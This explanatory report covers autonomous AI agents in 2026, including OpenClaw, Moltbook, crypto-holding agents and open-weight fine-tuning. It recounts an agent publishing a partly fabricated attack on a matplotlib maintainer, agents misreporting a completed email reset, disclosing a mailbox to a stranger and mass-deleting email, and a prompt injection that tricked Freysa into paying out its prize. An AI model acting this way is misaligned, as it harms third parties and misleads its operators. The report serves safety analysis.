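Steinberger has a point about the settings, and a person who never lets strangers message their agent avoids several of the eleven cases. The study did isolate its agents from personal computers; the sandbox he found missing was OpenClaw's own. But administrator rights played no part in Jarvis handing over a mailbox it was meant to have access to. The rule of one trusted person is also hard to keep once an agent handles email, since anyone can send it a message. Shapira and colleagues had described OpenClaw as an early product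 whose faults might well be fixable.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. The account had the crustacean emoji that OpenClaw users favour, as Willison (2026) noted, and its proposal was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new contributions, and he had written up this task as practice for beginners.

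The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word post about him on its blog. According to 404 Media, the agent accused him in the post of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code only because an AI had written it. Some of the post's details were made up. The agent later apologized, but the post stayed online.

Readers who arrived through the agent's blog often believed the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, though this was his impression and not a count. The news site Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about the story because it included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented.

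The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. By the operator's account, which Shambaugh published, the operator had set the agent's task but gave it very little day-to-day guidance. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set itself timed reminders for almost everything, and blog frequently. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied having ordered the post or read it in advance. After the criticism started, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally, and it went on running for six days.

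The operator also released the agent's `SOUL.md`, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back and not stand down. The default version of the file already includes instructions to have opinions and to update the file as the agent learns who it is. The operator could not say when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written it. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

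Shambaugh weighed three explanations:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack by itself | 75% | It worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and posted the attack in the eighth; it wrote long posts faster than a person could |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, has reason to play down their role, and could have sent messages at any point |
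| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people often pose as agents on Moltbook |

The first explanation is the most likely, but the activity record is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The record shows that a program was running through the night, but one short message from the operator would not have changed that pattern. Only the operator's logs could settle this, and Shambaugh had only the record of what the agent did on GitHub.

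Even on the first explanation, the agent's independence came from a person's instructions. Shapira and colleagues saw sustained activity only when someone explicitly asked for it, and MJ Rathbun's operator had done so.

Shambaugh argues that the precise degree of autonomy makes little difference to victims, because an operator who wants to harass people could now do so cheaply and anonymously. That seems right, but the difference matters a good deal to developers. They already test whether models refuse harmful requests, such as an order to defame someone, but a model that defames someone when told to fix bugs and stand its ground has a fault that may appear only after days in a particular scaffold.

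It is also unclear which developer should have found it. The operator switched between models from several providers, so that no company could see everything the agent was doing.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January. It reached 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. Posts about manifestos and consciousness got much of the attention. Willison (2026) called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet, and Elon Musk, quoted in a news report carried by LexisNexis, called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

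Humans produced much of the activity on the site. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University that estimated 54% of it came from people masquerading as bots. He could not tell whether that meant people who typed the posts themselves or people who told their agents what to write. 404 Media also found a huge amount of clearly human activity.

In practice, it is hard to separate what agents do on their own from what people tell them to do. For instance, Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it on Moltbook, and a person had installed its access to the site. Ash then posted a long account of its "nuclear" email reset that reads like unprompted boasting, in which it congratulated itself on refusing harmful requests even from authority figures. The number of registered agents is also hard to interpret, because registration does not show that an agent ever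 posted anything or that each one had a separate owner.

Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about what agents do when people leave them alone, but better evidence about their exposure to text from strangers. An agent may read a post on the site while it has its owner's email open. After Ash's post, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a credential. The listing had no further consequences, but one agent's account of events had become another's input without any person in between. MJ Rathbun's operator said that MJ Rathbun had also spent time on Moltbook early on, which is one possible source of the agent's combative tone.

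### Model, scaffold or operator?

The software, its settings and the model developers all contributed to the three best-documented OpenClaw incidents. Critics of OpenClaw tend to blame the software and its defenders tend to blame the settings, while model developers can reasonably point out that they built neither.

| Incident | Model | Scaffold | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's email reset | Proposed a drastic fix and reported a success that had not happened | No check of the report against the mailbox | Left out a tool for deleting email; let other people give orders |
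| Jarvis's disclosure | Withheld the number but handed over the email that contained it | No firm barrier between the owner's requests and a stranger's | Gave full mailbox access to an agent that strangers could message |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Wrote a personal attack without any jailbreak | Let the agent rewrite its own character and publish without approval | Told it not to ask, and kept it running |

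One way to divide the blame is to ask which single change would have prevented the harm. For the attack on Shambaugh, the simplest change was to the scaffold or its settings. If the agent had needed approval to publish, the post would have stayed a draft until the operator read it, whichever model was in use. An approval requirement would not have prevented Ash's false report, because the researcher approved the reset twice. A better model might have inferred that a local reset cannot delete an email on a server, and a scaffold could have checked the mailbox afterwards.

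Careless operators caused some of the problems. Panto reports that security researchers found about 40,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet. But expertise was not enough to prevent trouble. Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that an agent started mass-deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta whose job is to make AI behave as intended. In China, government agencies and state-owned firms warned their staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices.

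Some critics think the scaffold cannot be repaired. Dania Durnas of Aikido Security, whom Shambaugh quotes, argued that OpenClaw without its dangerous permissions is just ChatGPT with extra steps. AutoRedClaw reported more encouraging results. With the same Claude model, ZeroClaw stopped most of the attacks and did nearly as much ordinary work as OpenClaw. Part of OpenClaw's risk in early 2026 therefore came from its design rather than from the agent's usefulness.

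### From a hobby project to OpenAI

On 14 February, two weeks after OpenClaw got its final name, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents" and that OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project in a foundation with OpenAI's support, as Fortune (2026) reported. Altman expected the work to quickly become core to OpenAI's products.

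Steinberger now runs a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs and still works on OpenClaw. OpenAI supplies the project with computing for the models and a tool that looks for security flaws. Nvidia contributed engineers early on, and Tencent added full-time maintainers.

In his defence of the project, Steinberger argues that openness made it safer because so many people looked for security holes. Between 10 January and 30 April, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports. The maintainers closed 746 of them as invalid, including 95 of the 109 submitted as critical. Some described only the agent's ability to run commands, which is what it was designed to do. The maintainers fixed errors in how OpenClaw checked identities and approvals, blocked ways to escape its sandbox, and moved passwords out of prompts and logs.

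The same figures also support a less favourable reading. The project published 535 of the reports, or nearly five acknowledged problems a day for almost four months, while users were already trusting it with their email. The project was learning from failures, as iterative safety recommends, but the failures came after wide release instead of before each step towards it.

The software also changed too fast for outside testing to keep up. By July 2026 the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days. If a model developer had spent a month testing its new model in OpenClaw, the version it tested would have been about fourteen releases behind by the end. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August, after a gap of nearly seven weeks. Rudolph reports that 933 people contributed to it, 569 of them for the first time, and that it contained about half of all the code changes the project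 had ever accepted.

Version 2.0 made setup easier and added shared sessions, in which several people can work with one agent and hand tasks to each other without losing the agent's context. Few other features that teams had requested fit so badly with a security model that assumes one trusted person per agent, though colleagues are a smaller risk than strangers on Discord. The documentation for OpenClaw's October release, *v2026.10.1*, has pages on identity, roles and written policies, so the maintainers seem to be adapting the security model to shared use.

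In a post for programmers, OpenAI describes how it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally. It keeps them in Codex's sandbox, gives them their own identities, reviews their actions automatically and records what they do, while separate trusted services stay in control. Most ordinary users of OpenClaw had none of these safeguards in January.

OpenAI also began to sell a similar service. Its *Introducing the Agents API* (10 September 2026) describes a service that gives outside firms agents that can work for days in the scaffold behind Codex, on OpenAI's own machines if they wish. It came nine and a half months after Steinberger first published Warelay, a little longer than OpenAI took to follow the unofficial calendar server. Because OpenAI maintains the scaffold, it can test the model and the scaffold together before changing either. Customers who find the service's controls too tight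 can still run OpenAI's models in OpenClaw, whose installer now checks the user's computer for an existing ChatGPT subscription.

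## What happens when agents hold money and social media accounts?

Some agents have made real payments and moved the prices of crypto tokens, though people did more of the work than one would guess from the headlines. How independently an agent acts depends largely on who else can use its wallet and social media accounts.

### Who can use the private key

A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a private key, a very large secret number. The coins exist only as entries in a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. To make a payment, wallet software writes a transaction with the recipient and the amount, then uses the key to compute a signature. The other computers check that the signature matches the payer's address and update the ledger. The signature doesn't show whether a person or a program made it, and no bank can reverse the payment.

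When an agent pays, the model's tool call gives the recipient and the amount, and the scaffold signs the transaction with a stored key. The model never needs to see the key, but anyone who can read the scaffold's files can copy the key and spend the money.

| Arrangement | Who can move the money | What can stop a bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves each payment | The operator | The operator, if they read the request properly |
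| The wallet has spending limits | The agent, up to the limit, and whoever can change the limit | Code that checks the amount or the recipient |
| Hardware seals the key | Only the program inside the hardware | Only checks that people wrote in beforehand |

Limits on an agent work best when they are enforced outside the model. In ETHGlobal's *Vela*, a hackathon project, a program on the blockchain checks every trade and blocks any that is too large for the fund or uses a market that isn't on an approved list. An oversized trade therefore fails even if an attacker persuades the model to request it.

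Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent with a sealed key. Its program generated the key inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's administrator can't read. The hardware also issues a signed certificate with a fingerprint of the software, so outsiders can check that the published code is what is running.

This is good evidence that no person signed a payment, but weaker evidence that the agent was independent. People wrote its instructions, and its builders could switch off the machine. They also had to trust an outside service, OpenRouter, to run the model honestly.

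### Taking over a login

After an agent changes the password on an X account, the previous owner can still reset it by email or phone, and connected apps and logged-in devices keep their access. To give their program sole control, TEE_HEE's builders gave it both the X account and an email account with no recovery options. The program changed both passwords, linked X to that email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. It then posted every 30 minutes. As a safety measure, it was set to reveal the login to an administrator after seven days.

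An attacker who takes over the phone number linked to a social media account can sometimes take over the account too. In October 2024, hackers hijacked the X account of Andy Ayrey, the creator of a bot called Truth Terminal, apparently through a SIM swap, in which an attacker gets a mobile carrier to transfer someone's number. They promoted a fake token that reached a total value of $25 million, and made $600,000 before it fell by 98%, as Thuo (2024) reported in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*. The bot played no part in the hack, but its fame had made Ayrey's account worth stealing.

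### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, started a website in March 2024 on which two copies of Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly. Among other things, they invented a mock religion based on an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey fine-tuned one of Meta's open-weight Llama models on about 500 of the conversations and a paper about them, and connected the model to X that June. According to *Truth Terminal*, an online reconstruction of events, the model posted by writing commands in a simulated terminal.

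Ayrey said he monitored the posts and had deleted only two. But he told Agnew in an interview for *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he chose among branches of the model's output and steered towards novelty. So although the model wrote the text, Ayrey influenced what it wrote next.

In July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered the bot a grant. Its requests included a processor, fine-tuning and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, worth about $50,000, to a wallet Ayrey had created. According to Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...*, whoever controlled the wallet then moved most of the money through other wallets. In mid-October, Ayrey was still planning to let the model see its balance, so it probably couldn't yet check or spend the money.

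The reconstruction gives times for what happened next:

- **10 October, 10:11 pm:** Truth Terminal posts about an invented species, Goatseus Maximus.
- **11:17 pm:** An X user tells it about a new token of that name, GOAT.
- **11 October, 1:16 am:** Ayrey asks whether it endorses the token and would buy some.
- **1:28 am:** It endorses the token.

The model supplied the name and endorsed the token, but an anonymous person created it, another user brought it to the bot's attention, and Ayrey asked the question. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* quotes Ayrey saying the bot "didn't actually make it". Yet a few days later, Horowitz and Andreessen's (2024) podcast summary, *Truth Terminal*, called the bot autonomous and credited the grant with sparking its ambition to launch a token.

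GOAT's market value reached $300 million within a week and later passed $1 billion. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, which is far more than holders could have got by selling them all. The bot's own wallet held just under $500,000 in mid-October, mostly because holders had sent it tokens as gifts. Holders had a motive to believe the bot was an independent AI millionaire, because that story helped sell their tokens. According to the reconstruction, AI can manipulate markets. The endorsement does seem to have moved the price, but the bot endorsed a stranger's token at that stranger's request, which is more like a celebrity endorsement than trading.

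The wallets have since acquired a more conventional owner. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* reports that a non-profit formed in early 2025 to hold them.

### Persuading Freysa to pay

In a contest that opened on 22 November 2024, an agent called Freysa guarded a pot of cryptocurrency. Players paid to send it messages, and the pot would go to the first player who persuaded Freysa to release it. The model had two tools, `approveTransfer` and `rejectTransfer`. As Willison noted in *0xfreysa/agent*, anyone could inspect the code and prompt, which made this a fairer test of prompt injection than contests with hidden instructions.

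In all, 195 people sent 482 messages. The winner pretended to have opened a new session with administrator access, told the model that `approveTransfer` was for incoming payments, and offered a $100 donation. The model called the function, which was actually for outgoing payments, and this sent the winner the whole pot of 13.19 ether.

The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* puts the prize at $47,316. The first message cost $10, each later message cost 0.78% more than the one before, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. Under those rules, 482 messages would have added only about $37,000, so the pot must have included other money or gained from a rise in the price of ether.

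Freysa can more plausibly be said to have made a financial decision than Truth Terminal, because no person approved the final payment. But people provided all the money, set the goal and let a single tool call empty the prize pool. A daily limit in the code would have protected most of the money, but it would also have spoiled the game.

The project later moved towards sealed keys. *Freysa*, by onchainlu, describes a design in which a minimum number of committee members must approve any update. The documentation for the project's enclave software, *nitriding agent*, also describes an operator who can change settings after deployment, although some settings can be made permanent. People may therefore still be able to alter how a sealed agent works.

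### ElizaOS and a mistaken gift

Ayrey built his own connection between a model and X. ElizaOS, an open-source framework that appeared in late 2024 under the name Eliza, gave other builders ready-made parts. A builder writes a "character file" with the agent's background and style, then adds plugins for X, Discord or a cryptocurrency wallet. In the basic set-up, the operator puts the wallet's private key in a settings file, so the operator can spend the money as easily as the agent can. The model, not the framework, decides what to buy or post through the plugins the builder has added.

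By 2026, an operator could do the same with OpenClaw. In February, the programmer Nik Pash gave an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000, an X account and access to trading services. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, recalls telling the agent to be itself and have fun. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) instead gives the agent's purpose as turning $50,000 into $1 million.

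Strangers created a token in the agent's name, gave the agent 5% of the supply and directed the trading fees to its wallet. The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sent it to people who begged for money on X, and mocked them publicly.

Then a tool name longer than the model provider's limit of 200 characters crashed the session. OpenClaw normally prompts the model to save important facts before it condenses a long conversation, but the crash prevented this. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. The agent relearned its habit of giving tokens to beggars, but it did not relearn that it already owned about 52 million tokens.

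When someone asked for four SOL (a cryptocurrency), worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of its token. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the entire balance for the tokens it had just bought, and sent all of it.

Pash valued the gift at about $450,000 and Whale Alert at $441,788, but Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, estimated it at about $250,000. The recipient sold part of it for about $40,000. Explanations for the transfer also differ. Whale Alert cites observers who blamed a decimal or interface error. Pash's account is probably the best available because he could read the agent's logs, though outsiders can confirm only the transfer.

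The agent chose the recipient and the amount, and Pash had let it do so without anyone's approval. He was running an older version of OpenClaw, and believed a later one had fixed the bug. The lost tokens were a gift from strangers and were not part of his $50,000.

### How common payment tools have become

Stein counted 47 public MCP servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold rise roughly matches the growth in public tools of all kinds. The count measures the tools available to agents, not how much agents spent. Stein also found a trend towards tools for paying directly in cryptocurrency, which worries financial regulators because such payments get less oversight and are harder to reverse.

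Established payment companies are trying to supply the same ability with more controls. Coinbase's x402, introduced in May 2025, lets a website respond to an agent's request with a price, which the agent can pay in cryptocurrency before repeating the request. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, uses signed "mandates" as evidence of what the user authorised. Visa and Mastercard announced programmes in April 2025 that give agents substitute credentials in place of the card number. A cardholder can dispute a charge afterwards, so there would have been a procedure for contesting a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's.

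These systems can limit an agent's spending and prove who authorised it, but they can't determine whether a permitted purchase was sensible. They also don't restrict an operator who puts a private key in a settings file.

### What money and followers add

An operator can correct a wrong calendar entry later, but can recover a mistaken cryptocurrency payment only if the recipient chooses to return it. Reviewing an agent's activity once a day is therefore a reasonable safeguard against errors that can be undone, but it offers almost no protection against mistaken payments, which need to be checked before the agent sends them.

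An agent with money can also pay for abilities that its scaffold lacks. On the day of its mistake, Lobstar Wilde was paying strangers $500 each to carry out tasks. One sat at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without his phone, and another climbed a snowy peak in Utah. The agent refused to pay three people who had faked their submissions. Testing every tool in the scaffold might not have revealed to a developer that the agent could hire people for physical tasks. An agent could also pay for computing time, although none of these agents is known to have done so.

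An audience can act on an agent's post before anyone corrects it, and deleting the post does not undo any trades already made. On 21 October 2024, Truth Terminal briefly endorsed another token, Russell, and the token's price rose by 30% within hours, according to the reconstruction.

Access to money and access to social media also reinforce each other. In Pash's account, mockery of the mistaken gift led to more trading in the token, and the fees went to the agent's wallet, which held over $300,000 at the end of the day. An operator would normally restrict an agent after an error of that size, but this error was good publicity, and the agent spent the rest of the day giving away more money.

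## What changes when outsiders have the model's weights?

A builder who downloads a model's weights can change the model itself as well as the software around it. The builder can fine-tune it to call tools that its developer never trained it to use, usually for a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. The developer can't monitor this or take the model back. In 2023, outsiders who wanted an open-weight model to use tools reliably had to fine-tune it themselves. By 2026, many developers trained their models to use tools before release, which left outsiders with less to add.

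### Teaching a model to call tools

Suppose a developer releases a model that can chat but was never trained on tool calls. In the dentist scaffold, it might write "I'll check your calendar now" and stop, leaving the scaffold's code with nothing to run.

A fine-tuner can correct this with example conversations. Nous Research, a company that fine-tunes open-weight models, published a set of them in 2024. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), which used the set, the examples include a user's request, the schemas of the available tools, the model's tool call, the tool's response and a final reply. An example for the dentist agent would contain the schema for `find_events`, a request to move the appointment, a call with the search word "dentist", the search result and a one-sentence reply to the user. The conversations are synthetic, so nobody had to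 record real users.

A model takes in one long string of text, so the fine-tuner also needs a chat template, a fixed layout that turns a conversation into one. Special markers show where each turn begins and ends. The *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a format in which separate pairs of markers enclose the tool schemas, the model's call, and the tool's response. The scaffold looks for the call markers in the model's output, so it has to use the same template as the training data.

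During training, software goes through each example string and adjusts the weights to make the next piece of text more probable. Fine-tuners usually make these adjustments only for the model's tool calls and replies. The user's words and the tool's responses stay in the context, but the model isn't trained to produce them. If it were, it could learn to make up a search result instead of stopping to wait for one.

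### What the training costs

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs much less because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, W, turns a list of 4,096 inputs, x, into 4,096 outputs. It contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. Low-rank adaptation freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

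output = Wx + B(Ax)

At rank 16, A reduces the 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. Together, A and B contain 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula as the rank times the number of inputs plus outputs, so a rank of 8 would halve the number to train.

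For GPT-3, the method cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and performed as well as or better than full fine-tuning. Memory use fell by only a factor of three, because the computer still has to hold the whole frozen model. Training 0.8% of the weights also does not cut computation to 0.8%, because every example still has to pass through the full model.

Fine-tuning takes little compute, mainly because it uses so few examples. Davidson and colleagues estimated that teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% of the compute of its original training. For WebGPT, which learned to answer questions with a web browser, the figure was about 0.01%. Hardware can be a bigger obstacle. The full version of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that the American developer Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory. Eight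 of Nvidia's B300 chips would provide enough, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on common, benign datasets has had this effect. A builder who only wanted better calendar calls may end up with a less safe model, and won't know unless they test its safety again.

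### From Gorilla to Hermes

*Gorilla* appeared in May 2023, about three months after Meta released the first LLaMA models. Its builders fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to choose among machine-learning tools in public collections and write correct calls to them. They also trained it with the tools' documentation in its context so that it could adapt when the documentation changed. *ToolLLM* extended the approach to more than 16,000 web APIs that July.

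Nous Research released Hermes 3 in August 2024, within weeks of Llama 3.1, the model it was built on. Hermes 3 could call tools and was trained to plan and reason step by step. Meta had already trained its own chat version of Llama 3.1 to call tools, so Hermes 3 was mainly an alternative to that version. Fine-tuners also no longer had to write their own examples, because they could use public training sets. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites such sets, including one from Nous Research and a 2025 set from Nvidia for training agents.

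An example from 2025 was faster still. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, and within 11 days the chief executive of Perplexity, an AI search company, was posting about combining it with web search. Perplexity may not have fine-tuned the model to do this. When OpenAI's researchers later used Perplexity's research tool to estimate what browsing adds to an open-weight model, they could say only that it seemed to be R1, "scaffolded or fine-tuned with browsing". The case is good evidence that outsiders can add abilities quickly, but it doesn't show how much their training adds.

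### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI got better measurements by fine-tuning its own model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained private versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier developers had tested only the version they released, whereas a determined attacker would alter the model before using it.

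OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. It then took the attacker's place, using its own best training methods. It produced a version that almost never refused requests, and trained further versions to use tools for biology and cybersecurity. It trained the biology model with a web browser, and the cybersecurity model with a browser and a command line on 264 hacking puzzles.

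The baseline was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model still beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by a single point. It did about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit.

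In cybersecurity, training barely helped. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and without hints the model solved none of the exercises on simulated computer networks. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. The model also left the browser unused in 74% of its attempts. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more training of this kind added little, since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for agent work.

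That is encouraging if the worry is that outsiders will quickly turn a released model into a much more capable agent, but it is one result from one model. The scaffolds were also simple, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that one that tracks progress and hands parts of a task to other agents might have done better. They didn't test self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI's framework tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold. They also didn't study an ordinary agent with access to someone's email and money and months of memory.

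OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either domain. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. The main gap was that OpenAI would not publish the scores that would count as High, although it said it had set them in advance. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. METR was not asked to consider what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up heavily retrained the model and released the result for others to build on.

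### A later test, and a problem with comparisons

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Inkling to estimate the model's worst-case abilities and tested versions with weakened refusals. It also gave four outside organisations early access, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

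OpenAI had reasoned similarly, finding that on most biology tests some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. This comparison makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can download an equally dangerous one, but it can mislead over a series of releases. If ten developers each in turn release a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully report a small added risk while the total becomes large. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

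The comparison with other open models may also be inaccurate. OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the others. If so, gpt-oss was a smaller advance over those models than the tests suggested, but the existing danger was greater.

### No logs, no recall, no account

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If someone found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each existing copy would keep working until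 the person running it chose to replace it.

When an agent runs on private hardware, its developer has no logs to search after an accident and no account to close. Users can also switch off any filters that come with the model.

Some of the developer's control passes to hosting companies. Few people own eight B300 chips, so many users of the largest models rent access from a host, which could keep logs and turn customers away. But a customer turned away by one host can go to another, and smaller models don't need a host. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an open-weight model that runs on a laptop and completes 48.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a test of programming agents. A much larger model from the same family, Inkling 2 Small, completes 72.1%.

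Tse and colleagues, who work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, left loss of control out of their framework. They saw no substantial evidence that open-weight models pose a greater risk of it than closed models. They may be right, but much of the evidence would have to come from records of what agents did, which are harder to collect once a model's weights are open. Z.AI also has an interest in the answer because it publishes open-weight models.

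Developers are looking for protections that survive in the weights. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues find this more promising for whole fields of science than for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute tested the method on models that work with proteins and found that it worked but might not last through later fine-tuning (*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, 2026). Even if it lasted, it would be of little use against unwanted agents, because a model can call tools as long as it can write structured text and follow instructions, and no developer would remove those skills.

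Developers therefore have to make most of their safety decisions before release, and leave wider safety margins than they would for a closed model. They can also release in stages. Thinking Machines Lab first offered Inkling 2 Small only through its own service, on 5 November 2026, and planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside testers had finished. The service let people fine-tune the model while the company could still withdraw it. A week is long enough to catch obvious faults, but not those that appear only after an agent has built up a month of memories.

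Releasing a model's weights also has a safety benefit, because outsiders can examine its internal workings, which an API doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model. Some developers fund such work, including Thinking Machines Lab, which offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety projects on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

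### How far open weights trail

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so developers of closed models should usually meet new failures first, in systems they can monitor. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) gives an average lag from the research group Epoch AI and Mozilla's own estimate based on the length of tasks models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports Epoch AI's comparison of hacking skills.

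| Measure | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Frontier scores, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Epoch AI's general index, average | About 4 months | Mozilla |
| Length of task completed | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Even the longest of these periods leaves little time to learn from failures. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so an open-weight model with similar skills could appear before the company has reported on its own model.

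The lag also affects only a model's skills, not the tools and access a scaffold can give it. Four common programs for running models supported Inkling on the day of its release, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, so a builder could connect it that day to an existing scaffold with a browser and passwords. A model several months behind is good enough for much ordinary agent work. On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Inkling scored 74.1%, against 83.3% for Claude Fable 5, the best closed model in the comparison.

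### Models that arrive trained for tools

Inkling's developer intended it for agents from the start, and gpt-oss could already use a browser when OpenAI released it. Thinking Machines Lab went further with Inkling 2 Small, training it on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks in several scaffolds (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The company also tried out early versions under another name in OpenCode, a coding agent, to see how they handled real work.

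This gives developers back much of the influence they seemed to have lost in 2023. Meta did not train the first LLaMA to call tools, and outsiders added the skill afterwards. A company that trains a model for long unattended work chooses to add that skill itself, and it can test the result in popular scaffolds before anyone downloads it. It can also leave some of this training out. A fine-tuner could try to add it later, but OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity suggests that targeted training can't easily make up for weak general skills such as managing time and recovering from mistakes.

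## What can a closed-model provider do about third-party agents?

The provider of a closed model can within hours cut off any agent that uses the model, because every request goes through the provider's service. Working out which agents to cut off is much harder, and an operator who loses access can often switch to another company's model. Anthropic and Google both restricted outside scaffolds in 2026, mainly to protect their computing capacity.

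### What the provider can see

Suppose the dentist agent runs on Claude in a scaffold Anthropic has never tested. Anthropic receives everything in the context, including the tool descriptions and any emails the scaffold has put there, and it has Claude's tool calls. It does not see the tools run, so if the scaffold reports that `send_email` succeeded, Anthropic can't check the mailbox to confirm it.

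Often another company stands between the provider and the operator. A firm that sells agents holds the API account, so the provider may not know who the firm's customers are. Other requests arrive through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, or through routers such as OpenRouter, which give access to many companies' models. If an operator switches between different providers' models, as MJ Rathbun's did, each provider gets only some of the requests.

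Providers have eight main levers:

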